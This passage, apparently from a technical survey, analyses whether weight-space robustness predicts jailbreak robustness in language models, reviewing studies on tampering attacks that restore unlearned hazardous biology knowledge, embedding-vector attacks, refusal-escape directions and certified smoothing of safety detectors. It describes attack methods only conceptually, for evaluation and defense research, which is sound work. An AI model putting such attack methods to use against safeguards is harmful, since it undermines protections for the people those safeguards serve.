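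A real block also adds the attention output directly to its result, bypassing the MLP. The MLP's last bias term must then also change by $a_C-a$, and a model with many blocks needs both changes in every block. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with context matched those with altered weights to about one part in a million.

Many current models have no such bias terms. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn et al., 2025) extends the result to these models using two definitions. A function is input-controllable if, for any two nonzero inputs, some change to its parameters makes its output on the first equal its previous output on the second. It is output-controllable if, for a fixed nonzero input, some change to its parameters shifts its output by any desired vector. An exact weight change exists if the inner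 part of the MLP is input-controllable, the outer part is output-controllable and the vectors involved aren't zero. Any function that begins by multiplying its input by matrices is input-controllable, again regardless of the matrices' rank.

Output control fails if a block normalizes its MLP's output to a fixed length and has no trainable scale afterwards, because the output then stays on a sphere and can't shift by an arbitrary vector. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built this way. Google's Gemma models have a trainable scale for each dimension, and the method finds the new scale by dividing by the MLP's output in that dimension. Every entry of that output must be nonzero, and small entries lead to very large changes.

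In tests on Gemma 3 1B, the model with altered weights and no context produced the same tokens as the original model with context when run in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two agreed on 87.5 percent of tokens, and a modified method that relies less on the scale restored full agreement. As with $\sigma_{\min}$, a solution can exist mathematically but be too large to be very useful.

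In these theorems, unlike in fine-tuning, the weight change depends on the current token. Each word the model writes requires new weights, so a 200-word answer corresponds to at least 200 different weight changes. Dherin and colleagues conclude that in general no single fixed change can replace a context exactly. They also compute fixed approximations by fitting one matrix to the changes for up to 100 sample inputs. In a one-layer model trained on linear regression, the approximation improved on new inputs as the number of samples grew.

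Both papers show that every context corresponds to weight changes, but neither works in the reverse direction, so they don't establish that every weight change corresponds to a context. The equivalence holds for harmless contexts as well as jailbreaks, so a matching weight change doesn't indicate that a context is dangerous.

The size of the weight change could be more informative. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request and would still refuse after any change to its MLP weights smaller than some threshold. If adding a paragraph to the request is equivalent to weight changes below that threshold throughout the answer, the paragraph can't make the model comply. But the threshold can't be too large in a useful model. A sentence of context often should change the answer, for example by supplying a fact the model didn't know, and the equivalent weight changes must then lie outside any region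 where the answer stays the same. A basin measured with random noise doesn't contradict this, because random noise almost never points in the same direction as the weight change for a particular sentence.

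## Experiments on whether weight robustness and input robustness go together

Neither these identities nor Chen and colleagues' theorem on token swaps shows whether models that tolerate changes to their weights also tolerate adversarial inputs in practice. Researchers have tested this in image classifiers and, less directly, in language models. The two kinds of robustness often occur together, but they are only loosely related, and none of the experiments below isolates the embedding matrix.

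### Training against weight changes

In the most direct test, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and then attacked them with perturbed images. Their main results are for a PreActResNet-18 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, searches for a harmful change of length at most 32/255.

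This tiny change, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image, shifts each by about half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, weight change 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, weight change 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial training, each number changes by up to 8/255 | 58.3% | 52.4% |
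| Adversarial training, total length up to 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial training, total length up to 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |

Adam and SGD are ordinary training algorithms. SAM normally runs on top of SGD, so SGD's 11.4 percent is probably a fairer baseline for SAM's 25.4 percent than Adam's 3.4 percent, which the headline comparison uses. If so, 8 of the 22 percentage points between Adam and SAM come from using SGD instead of Adam, and the other 14 come from the weight perturbations.

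Fourteen points is still a real gain, and clean accuracy does not fall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAM can replace adversarial training when accuracy matters more than robustness, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy too much. Their own results weaken this argument. Adversarial training with small input changes (the last row) lowers clean accuracy by only 2.2 points relative to SGD and reaches nearly twice SAM's best robust accuracy.

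The pattern is similar on other image sets. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy is 31.7 percent with SGD, up to 51.8 percent with SAM in the main comparison, and 79.5 or 84.8 percent with adversarial training. SAM helps much less with DeiT, an image classifier that uses the transformer design found in language models. It raises DeiT's robust accuracy from 21.3 to 24.2 percent, though this comparison seems to use a weak setting of SAM.

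Zhang and colleagues also added weight perturbations to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which raised robust accuracy from 79.5 to 80.1 percent for one form and from 84.8 to 86.3 percent for the other. So weight perturbations add little when training already covers input changes, as one would expect if the two methods protect against overlapping problems.

The benefit also depends on the kind of input change. One of the attacks, Pixle, rearranges pixels instead of slightly changing their values. Under this attack, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 1.8 percent with SGD, 5.4 percent with SAM and 10.5 percent with the better form of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary corruptions such as fog and snow, plain SAM did slightly worse than SGD (32.6 against 34.9 percent), and both forms of adversarial training did much worse than either. A reworded prompt seems more like a rearranged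 image than one with every pixel slightly brighter, so results for small changes to pixel values may not predict robustness to jailbreaks well.

In the one test on text, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, then ran two attacks that replace words to try to flip the label. Compared with ordinary training, SAM lowered the success rate of one attack from 22.7 to 17.1 percent and that of the other from 84.1 to 74.5 percent. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 84.6 percent with SAM and 84.4 percent with ordinary training.

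This test is the closest of these to Chen and colleagues' theorem, which also concerns replacing tokens in a fixed text. The improvement is encouraging, but the stronger attack still succeeds about three times in four. DistilBERT is also used as a classifier here, so the experiment doesn't test whether attacks can get past a model's refusals.

On the same task, the effect of adversarial training depended on which attack supplied the added examples. Training on examples from the stronger attack lowered that attack's success rate to 71.7 percent, slightly lower than with SAM. Training on examples from the weaker attack raised the stronger attack's success rate to 86.8 percent, compared with ordinary training. Weight perturbations may have an advantage in text because they aren't tailored to a particular attack, although one dataset and two attacks are weak evidence for this.

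SAM perturbs the weights of every layer, so these results can't show how much of the benefit comes from perturbing the first layer. Perturbing only that layer with SAM would test the identity between weight and input changes more directly.

### A language model trained with noisy weights

Chen and colleagues trained a language model to tolerate random changes to its weights. For each training example, their method adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to all the parameters, computes the gradient at the noisy parameters, and uses it to update the original ones. This is meant to widen the basin, the region around the trained parameters where the loss stays low.

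They used this method to pre-train a GPT-2-style model with 127 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and trained a second model without noise for comparison. They then fine-tuned both on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. The ordinary model's loss rose from 2.94 to 3.49, and the noise-trained model's from 2.97 to 3.37. Training with noise therefore reduced forgetting by about a quarter, but made the model slightly worse at predicting web text before fine-tuning.

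In a shorter comparison of several training methods, Chen and colleagues report a "strict correspondence" between tolerance of noise and resistance to forgetting. Their method usually came out best on both when the changes were large, but the correspondence fails for continuous dropout, which multiplies a model's activations by random noise during training. A model trained with the milder setting of continuous dropout tolerated noise in its weights much better than one trained ordinarily, with a loss of 4.97 compared with 7.41 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.035. But it also forgot more. At the largest fine-tuning distance on mathematical text, its loss was 11.79, compared with 7.64 for ordinary training, and the results on code were similar.

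Chen and colleagues also describe the damage from random noise as an empirical upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning. Their figures contradict this for weight changes of equal length. Fine-tuning the ordinary model on C4, another collection of web text, raised its loss on OpenWebText to 8.53, while random noise raised it to 7.41. If the units in their results are right, the fine-tuning change was only a hundredth as long as the noise. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a consistent direction, and a short move in a bad direction can do more harm than a long random one.

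These experiments measure forgetting and ordinary benchmark performance, and none of them tests the noise-trained model on adversarial prompts. A jailbreak test would reveal little anyway, because the model was pre-trained on web pages and fine-tuned on Alpaca, and neither stage specifically trains it to refuse harmful requests. The claim that wider basins improve resistance to jailbreaks therefore rests on the theorem about token swaps.

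Chen and colleagues do test one jailbreak prompt in a case study, but on Qwen2.5-7B. The original model and the copies with noisy weights all refused, in slightly different words. This is evidence that a refusal can survive weight noise, but it is little evidence about attacks, since the prompt had already failed against the original model.

They also conclude that larger models resist jailbreaks better, because the measured basins of Qwen2.5 models grow wider between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The conclusion about jailbreaks is again an inference from the theorem. Testing it would require attacking models of different sizes and comparing the results.

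### Flat regions around wrong answers

A wide basin is a form of flatness, and flatness doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are right. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) show what flatness guarantees about input changes and the limits of that guarantee.

They begin with the identity between weight and input changes in a linear model and warn that it oversimplifies nonlinear networks. To get around this, they apply it at the last layer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the feature vector that the earlier layers compute from an image $x$, and let $w$ be the last weight matrix, which turns these features into class scores. If a small change to the image moves the features from $\phi(x)$ to $\phi(x)+\Delta A\phi(x)$, where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix and $\Delta$ a small number, then

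$$w\big(\phi(x)+\Delta A\phi(x)\big)=(w+\Delta wA)\,\phi(x).$$

This is the identity that Petzka and colleagues used, with features in place of inputs. If the earlier layers stretch any input change by at most a factor $L$, and the feature vector has length at least $r$, then an input change of length $\delta$ gives $\Delta\le L\delta/r$.

Walter and colleagues measure flatness with a simplified version of Petzka and colleagues' measure, which they call relative sharpness. For one image, it is

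$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j),$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$. A low $\kappa$ means that the loss is flat. For a model at a minimum of the loss, they prove that an input change of length at most $\delta$ raises the loss by no more than

$$\frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\delta^3L^6km}{24r^3},$$

where $k$ and $m$ are the dimensions of the last weight matrix.

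The first term shrinks to zero as the model becomes flatter, but the second doesn't depend on $\kappa$. Even for a perfectly flat model, therefore, the bound keeps the loss increase below a given level only within a limited radius. Beyond that radius, the loss may rise sharply, so flatness gives local but not global robustness. The radius can also be very small, because doubling $L$ multiplies the second term by 64.

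The bound also drops a term that depends on the gradient of the loss, because the gradient is zero at a minimum. This is a weakness when the bound is applied to individual images, because with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for a single image is zero only if the model gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1. Walter and colleagues don't present the result as a tight practical guarantee.

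The formula for $\kappa$ also shows how a confident mistake can look as flat as a confident correct answer. The formula does not include the correct label. With two classes, the sum in the formula is 0.5 if the model gives each a probability of 0.5, but only 0.02 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, whichever class is correct.

Walter and colleagues observed this in attacks on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They changed each image over ten steps, by at most 8/255 per pixel value, and measured sharpness after every step. Sharpness rose at first and peaked at the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. It then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. The attacked images ended up in broad regions where the model was confidently wrong, which Walter and colleagues call the "Uncanny Valley". They report consistent results for three other architectures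 and for CIFAR-100.

In another experiment, they made a trained network flatter by multiplying its last weight matrix by factors of up to 50. Along the path of a weak attack, the loss of the flattest version barely changed at first, then rose sharply. The flatter network was no harder to fool, because multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number never changes which score is highest. Any image that fools the original network therefore also fools the flattened one.

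All of these experiments use image classifiers without attention layers. Walter and colleagues also argue that the last layer determines the curvature of the whole network, but they exempt transformers because attention can add curvature. Their bounds don't apply directly to language models. The point about confidence probably does apply, since a model complying with a harmful request may give its next word as high a probability as one that is refusing. One could test this by adding noise to a model's weights during a successful jailbreak and checking whether compliance is as stable as refusal.

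Chen and colleagues reply to this work in an appendix. They "thoroughly agree" that flatness is only local, since a useful classifier has to change its answer somewhere and so can't be flat everywhere. But they argue that local robustness may be enough for fine-tuning, which usually moves the parameters only a short distance, whereas an attacker can search widely for an input that makes the model fail. They also value the link between flatness and confidence, because they want to preserve answers that are already correct.

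This reply is reasonable for harmless fine-tuning, but it doesn't answer the objection about jailbreaks, since an attacker can leave the region where the guarantee holds. It doesn't fully cover fine-tuning either. One of their runs on harmful data moved the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B by only 0.071, compared with 3.14 in a run on Alpaca. They also report that safety collapses quickly along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, so a short distance is reassuring only if the direction is harmless too.

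### Predicting input attacks from tampering

Safety evaluators can't try every prompt, so it would help if a model's response to tampering predicted its response to unforeseen attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each version had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case hazardous biology. Eight unlearning methods produced eight snapshots each, and the remaining model was one that other researchers had published.

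An attack's success was measured by how much it raised a model's score on a multiple-choice biology test. The original model answered 70 percent of the questions correctly. The best version from each unlearning method scored between 24 and 32 percent, close to guessing.

Che and colleagues compared five attacks that change only the prompt with six that they class as tampering. Two of the six alter the model's internal vectors, one at the embedding layer and one in a later layer. The other four change the weights, one by pruning (deleting the less important ones), one by fine-tuning on harmless text, and two by different forms of fine-tuning on biology text. The embedding-layer attack perturbs the embeddings, which is a change to the input, so any correlation between it and the prompt attacks isn't evidence about weight changes.

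The success rates of the five prompt attacks were closely correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97). Correlations between tampering and prompt attacks were generally weaker and more varied, but were clearly positive for the two attacks on internal vectors, for pruning and for fine-tuning on harmless text. Adding tampering results to a statistical model improved its predictions of the worst prompt attack's success from 0.77 to 0.83, on a measure where 1 is perfect, but didn't consistently improve its predictions of prompt attacks' average success.

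The 65 versions provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because most are snapshots from the same eight training runs and all descend from one model. Che and colleagues warn that the points aren't independent and say they use the p-values only for "geometric intuition".

Their more practical finding is that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate of how much knowledge prompt attacks can recover. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of the two forms of biology fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The same held for 60 of the 65 when the UK AI Security Institute contributed an attack that most of the team couldn't see.

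A conservative estimate is not necessarily a good predictor, however. Fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points within 16 training steps for every unlearning method that left the model useful. An attack this strong will usually beat the prompt attacks, whether or not their results are correlated.

Of two unlearned models that both scored 26 percent before any attack, the one that resisted prompt attacks better was more vulnerable to tampering. It came from representation rerouting, which trains a model to send its internal vectors on the unwanted topic in unrelated directions. The best prompt attack raised its score only to 28 percent, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66 percent. The other model came from a method that disrupts activations on harmful text. The best prompt attack raised its score to 34 percent, and the best tampering attack raised it to 57 percent. Across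 the best models from all eight methods, the correlation between the score increases from prompt attacks and those from tampering is only about 0.4, and much of it comes from the lowest and highest points.

Representation rerouting also counts against the broader idea that fragile weights explain fragile inputs. A weight change removed nearly all of the model's protection, while the prompt attacks removed almost none. A better prompt attack may exist, but the model's degree of vulnerability to tampering did not predict how well the available prompt attacks would work.

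Che and colleagues repeated the study with jailbreaks, using nine existing variants of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning worked better than the best of the five prompt attacks on every variant except one, which its developers had trained to comply with any request. The success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of these prompt attacks, although nine models are too few to rule out a correlation.

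They also tried Cascade, a commercial attack from Haize Labs that spreads over several turns of conversation. Tampering results correlated well with Cascade's success, but tampering usually did no more damage than Cascade. So the estimate was conservative for single prompts but not for this stronger attack, which a real user could carry out. An evaluator can use tampering to look for weaknesses that prompts have missed, but its success rate isn't a reliable upper limit on what prompts can achieve.

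The estimate may not carry over to other tasks either. On a different biology evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute, most tampering attacks were only weakly predictive after adjusting for the models' scores on the first test. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text were better predictors.

### Whether the embedding matrix explains the correlation

The first-layer identity can't explain why some of the 65 versions in Che and colleagues' study are more robust than others. Models that give way to weight changes often give way to prompts too, which might look like confirmation of the identity, but all the versions started with the same embedding matrix $W$. According to the training settings, three of the eight unlearning methods alter only a few layers between the third and the seventh, so versions from these methods still have exactly the same $W$, with the same rank and smallest singular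 value, yet their resistance to attack varies.

The tampering also extends far beyond the first layer, since full fine-tuning can change every parameter and pruning removes weights throughout the network. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it. If the knowledge is only weakly suppressed, many kinds of change will expose it, including a new prompt, a few steps of fine-tuning and the deletion of some weights.

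This explanation doesn't require $W$ to be onto, so we would expect the same correlation in a model like ALBERT, whose factorized embedding matrix lacks full row rank. A missing correlation, as with the nine jailbreak models, wouldn't refute the identity, because the identity doesn't determine how large a harmful change must be or whether any text can produce it.

A better test would change $W$ alone in some trials and a single later layer in others, with changes that disturb the model's ordinary performance equally. If changes to $W$ predicted the success of prompt attacks no better than changes to the later layer did, the first-layer identity would probably not explain the link.

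## Why a first-layer bound does not bound jailbreaks

Two models can give identical answers to every prompt even if one has an embedding matrix of full rank and the other has one of rank 1. So the rank of $W$ can't determine whether a model resists jailbreaks. A bound on changes to the first layer's input uses more information than the rank, but it covers only small changes, and a jailbreak can change the input by a large amount.

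### A rank-1 copy of any model

Take any model with embedding matrix $W$, whose column $w_i$ is the vector of token $i$. Replace $W$ with a matrix $W'$ whose first row is $1, 2, 3, \dots, V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, and whose other rows are zero. Token $i$ now has the vector $(i, 0, \dots, 0)$. All the token vectors lie on one line, so $W'$ has rank 1.

Then insert a network $G$ between $W'$ and the rest of the model. It reads only the first entry $t$ of its input and computes

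$$G(t)=w_1+\sum_{i=1}^{V-1}a_i\max(t-i,\,0),\qquad a_1=w_2-w_1,\quad a_i=w_{i+1}-2w_i+w_{i-1}\ \text{ for } i\ge 2.$$

As $t$ grows, $G(t)$ travels in a straight line from $w_1$ to $w_2$, turns towards $w_3$, and so on through all the original token vectors. For the toy matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), this gives

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G(t)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\max(t-1,0)+\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\max(t-2,0).$$

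Setting $t$ to 1, 2 and 3 returns the three original columns. For Qwen2.5-7B, $G$ would need one hidden layer with 151,664 units and about 544 million weights, roughly as many as $W$ has.

Everything after $G$ is unchanged, including the output matrix, so the copy has the same hidden states, logits and answers as the original on any text. Generated tokens also pass through $W'$ and $G$ when they become input, so long conversations match too. Exactly the same jailbreaks therefore work on both models.

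The smallest singular value doesn't determine robustness to text either. Because $G$ ignores all entries after the first, we can fill the other rows of $W'$ with anything without changing the model's answers to text. If these rows are orthogonal to the first row and to each other, and each has length $s$, the matrix is onto and its smallest singular value is $s$, for any positive $s$ up to the length of the first row.

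Rescaling can also change how much noise the embedding matrix tolerates, just as it changes other measures of flatness. If we multiply every token vector by 1,000 and have $G$ divide by 1,000, the basin in these weights becomes a thousand times wider, yet every jailbreak still works. The wider basin covers no additional token swaps, because the token vectors are also a thousand times further apart. A basin's width is therefore informative only relative to the distances between token vectors.

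Although nobody would train a model this way, the construction rules out any general proof of robustness to text based on the rank, smallest singular value or noise tolerance of $W$ alone. The original and the copy do respond differently to relaxed inputs, which in the rank-1 copy can only move each position along the bent path through the token vectors.

### Control over vectors and control over text

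Each position in a text prompt must use one of the token vectors, not a point between them. Someone who can set the vectors directly has far more control over the model. Fort (2025) measured the difference in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, using a search that changed the vectors of the first few tokens in a text to make the model produce a particular random continuation. The length of continuation that the search could force with a 50 percent success rate grew in proportion to the number of vectors it could change.

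| Model | Length of each vector | Output tokens controlled per vector |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 |

Fort also tried replacing tokens in Pythia 70M and needed about eight input tokens to control one output token. A vector therefore gave about 200 times as much control as a token. Fort explains most of this difference by counting bits. A vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each holds 8,192 bits, while a choice among 50,304 tokens holds about 16, which predicts a ratio of roughly 500. Tokens gave more control per bit, probably because the model was trained on tokens and not on arbitrary vectors.

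If the counting argument is right, control should also grow in proportion to vector length, but the evidence for this is weaker. The largest Pythia model has longer vectors than the 1.4B model but gives less control per vector, and Phi-1 gives only a third as much as the Pythia model with vectors of the same length. All the figures also depend on how good the searches were, and a better search might find more control with either vectors or tokens.

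Fort's experiments do not show that a small change to a vector is enough to control the output. Fort states no limit on how far the vectors could move, and in one published example, single entries move by as much as 8. The experiments also used random tokens as targets and did not involve refusals.

An ordinary user can't set these vectors, but Fort points to two designs that could allow it. Some retrieval systems insert documents into a model as vectors instead of text, which gives control to whoever runs the retrieval. Some models that accept images turn them into vectors placed among the token vectors. Anyone who can upload an image to such a model has a partly continuous input, although the image encoder limits which vectors are possible.

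Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that control over vectors is in principle complete. "Surjective" is another word for onto, here applied to a whole network instead of a matrix. In most current transformers, each layer normalizes its input, computes something from the result and adds that to the original input:

$$g(x)=x+f(N(x)),$$

where $N$ is the normalization and $f$ is the attention layer or MLP. Normalized vectors have limited length, so $f(N(x))$ can't be longer than some number $M$. In one dimension, $g(x)$ therefore stays within $M$ of $x$. As $x$ runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, $g(x)$ does too, without jumps, so it passes through every value. In more dimensions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is. Reaching a target $y$ requires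 an $x$ that equals $y-f(N(x))$. The right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, so such an $x$ exists. Every layer of this kind is onto, and so is any stack of them.

If $W$ is also onto, every sequence of final hidden vectors can be produced by some sequence of relaxed inputs. The rank-1 copy lacks this property, because a prompt of $T$ relaxed tokens gives it only $T$ free numbers, too few to cover a space of $Td$ dimensions. Yet the copy and the original answer all text identically, so this property doesn't determine whether a text jailbreak exists.

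The theorem also holds for any continuous $f$, with or without refusal training, so it can't distinguish models that are easy to jailbreak from those that are hard to jailbreak. Jiang and Haghtalab note that the identity function, which only repeats its input, is surjective, and that anyone who wants to force a particular output must already know that output. They add that directions with small singular values may require very large or unusual inputs, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the input change to be small.

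Their results assume direct control of the input vectors and, as they write, don't directly apply to attacks through prompts. In a demonstration on GPT-2, they found input vectors that made the last layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training. But their procedure chooses a separate input vector for every token of the output. In normal use, an attacker chooses only the prompt, and the model's own tokens fill the positions after it.

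Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that a two-step version of generation is not onto, and call this limitation "arguably reassuring". A stack of layers can move a vector by at most some constant $C$. If the first output vector $b_1$ becomes the next input, the second output must lie within $C$ of $b_1$, so pairs of outputs farther apart than $C$ are impossible. But real language models turn $b_1$ into a token and use that token's vector as the next input, so the result offers little reassurance about text.

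They take surjectivity as further evidence that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence and that developers also need filters. This may well be good advice, but the theorem supports it only against attackers who can supply vectors rather than text. There are finitely many text prompts of any given length, and a model could in principle refuse all the harmful ones.

### What later layers do with a small change

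Suppose two prompts of equal length do give the first layer nearly the same vectors, $u$ and $v$. Their effect on the output depends on the rest of the model, $F$. If $F$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the most by which it can stretch any difference between inputs, then

$$\|F(u)-F(v)\|\le L\,\|u-v\|,\qquad L\le L_1L_2\cdots L_N,$$

where $L_1$ to $L_N$ are the constants of the $N$ blocks. If the output has to move by at least $m$ before the model stops refusing, the model is safe against any change with $\|u-v\|<m/L$. A first-layer bound limits $\|u-v\|$. Without a value for $L$, it implies nothing about the output.

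The product of the blocks' constants can be enormous. If each of the 28 blocks in Qwen2.5-7B could double a change, the product would be about 268 million. The model would usually amplify a change far less than that, because the direction that one block stretches most is rarely the one that the next block stretches most. But a guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and one with $L$ = 268 million is useless.

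Attention makes the problem worse, because on unrestricted inputs it has no finite Lipschitz constant at all. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average, and the weights themselves depend on the vectors through an exponential. Consider a layer with one-dimensional vectors and all its matrices equal to 1, and suppose the inputs at three positions are $a$, $-a$ and $q$. The output at the third position is

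$$\frac{a\,e^{aq}-a\,e^{-aq}+q\,e^{q^2}}{e^{aq}+e^{-aq}+e^{q^2}}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ at $q=0$ is $(2a^2+1)/3$. This is 1 for $a=1$, 67 for $a=10$ and 6,667 for $a=100$, so no single constant bounds it for every $a$. A tiny change in $q$ shifts attention from one distant value to another.

Normalization before the attention layer limits the length of the layer's inputs, which restores a finite bound on how much attention can amplify a change in them. The size of that bound depends on the trained weights. But normalization can also enlarge small changes. If a token vector's entries are typically around 0.02, rescaling them to a typical size of 1 makes the vector about 50 times longer, and a small change at right angles to the vector grows by the same factor.

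Jiang and Haghtalab's constant $C$ gives a different bound. If a stack of layers moves every vector by at most $C$, two inputs that are $\|u_i-v_i\|$ apart at position $i$ have outputs at most $\|u_i-v_i\|+2C$ apart there. This holds for every input, but the term $2C$ doesn't shrink as the inputs get closer, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a small enough change is harmless.

Generation is another source of amplification. If the first word of a refusal and the first word of a compliant answer have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change in the logits can determine which one the model outputs. The model then continues from that word, so the two answers may have nothing in common.

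Chen, Dong and colleagues, who proposed the link between weight noise and jailbreaks, don't need a value for $L$ because they bound a model's average behaviour over Gaussian noise in its weights. Averaging over this noise limits how fast the result can change, whatever the later layers do. The bound applies to that average, but users normally talk to a single model without noise, which could respond differently to a particular prompt.

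### Prompts with other words or another length

A first-layer bound compares two prompts position by position. Replacing " France" with " Spain" in "What is the capital of France?" changes only one position, but it changes the correct answer. Rephrasing the question as "Name the city where the French government sits" keeps the same answer while changing nearly every position. A jailbreak can rewrite a request this thoroughly, or leave it unchanged and add paragraphs around it. Both changes are large by any position-by-position measure.

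In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026), Chen, Liu and Cao propose a theory in which such jailbreaks still depend on small steps. They ask whether slightly shifting the vectors of a harmful prompt can move the model towards answering while it still interprets the request as harmful. They take the gradient of a score for answering rather than refusing, with respect to all the input vectors, and remove the part that would also change how the model interprets the request. The remainder is a "refusal-escape direction". If the gradient were (3, 4) and only the first entry affected the interpretation, this direction would be (0, 4).

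Ideally, nothing would remain, since refusal would depend only on whether the request is harmful. Chen, Liu and Cao prove that, under certain conditions, no model can achieve this exactly on a whole region of harmful inputs and also behave as intended on harmless ones. The proof uses the fact that if two real-analytic functions agree on any small region, they agree everywhere on the connected region around it. So if removing the directions requires one function and good behaviour on harmless inputs requires another, the same layers can't compute both.

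The conclusion depends on the word "exactly". Two analytic functions can be nearly equal on one region and very different on another, so a model could make the refusal-escape directions very small and still be useful. Chen, Liu and Cao acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough in practice. They also don't prove that the two required functions differ in any actual model.

The experiments cover five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and five existing types of jailbreak, with 100 successful cases for each pairing of model and jailbreak. To compare a short request with a longer jailbreak, the paper pads the request with placeholders whose vectors are all zeros. It reports that the added positions expose refusal-escape directions, but this result follows partly from how the method defines those directions. The method treats the whole gradient at the unpadded prompt as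 the part that affects interpretation, so the refusal-escape direction there is zero by definition. Any influence that the new positions have on the answer then counts as an escape direction.

They also moved the vectors gradually in a straight line from the padded request to the jailbreak, and checked where a separate safety model first judged the output harmful. In a substantial share of cases this happened in the first half of the path, and often within the first 5 percent. Almost all the points on this path are mixtures that no text can produce.

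This could mean that a very small step is enough to defeat a refusal, but normalization may explain part of it. A placeholder starts at zero, so 5 percent of the way along the path, its vector is 5 percent of the final token's vector. It already points in the same direction, and the first normalization layer scales it up to nearly full size. The model may therefore receive much of the jailbreak's text almost immediately, even though the step is small before normalization.

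All these measurements require full access to a model's weights and internal vectors. Chen, Liu and Cao didn't compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones or with harmless rewordings, and list this as future work. Without that comparison, the directions describe what happens when a jailbreak succeeds, but may not predict which prompts will succeed.

### Guarantees computed on text

Some guarantees are measured in changed tokens instead of distances between vectors. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compute such guarantees for a safety detector, a language model instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful. They run the detector on many noisy copies of the prompt, and the smoothed detector flags the original if the share of flagged copies is above a threshold. This averaging over noise is called randomized smoothing, and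 here random edits to the text replace Gaussian noise in the weights.

In one version, the noise replaces each token with a mask with probability $\beta$. Suppose an attacker changes $d$ tokens of a prompt. With probability $\beta^d$, the noise masks all $d$ of them, and the noisy copy no longer contains any trace of the change. In the worst case, the detector fails on all other copies. If it flagged a share $p$ of the copies of the original prompt, it therefore flags at least

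$$p-(1-\beta^d)$$

of the copies of the altered one. Nothing in this argument depends on the embedding matrix, its rank or the Lipschitz constant of any layer. The guarantee also holds directly for prompts that someone could type.

The guaranteed share falls quickly as $d$ grows. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and a detector that flags every copy of the original, the share is 10 percent after one changed token, 1 percent after two and 0.01 percent after four. Chen, Wei and colleagues still get useful-looking results because they set the threshold at 0.0046 percent, so one flagged copy in about 22,000 is enough. At that threshold, even a perfect detector can't have a certified radius (the largest number of changed tokens for which the guarantee still holds) above four with $\beta$ = 0.1, or above seven with $\beta$ = 0.25.

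The experiment used 50 harmful requests and a million noisy copies of each. The table gives the average number of token substitutions, anywhere in the prompt, that the smoothed detector provably withstands when $\beta$ = 0.1.

| Model used as detector | Noise masks tokens | Noise replaces tokens at random |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
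| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

In a second setting, they left the first ten tokens of the prompt free of noise, appended 20 repetitions of a padding string and used $\beta$ = 0.25. The Llama-3-8B detector then withstood an average of 6.57 substitutions with masking and 6.41 with random replacement. These substitutions were within the padded region, and the result doesn't certify the detector against an added passage of arbitrary length.

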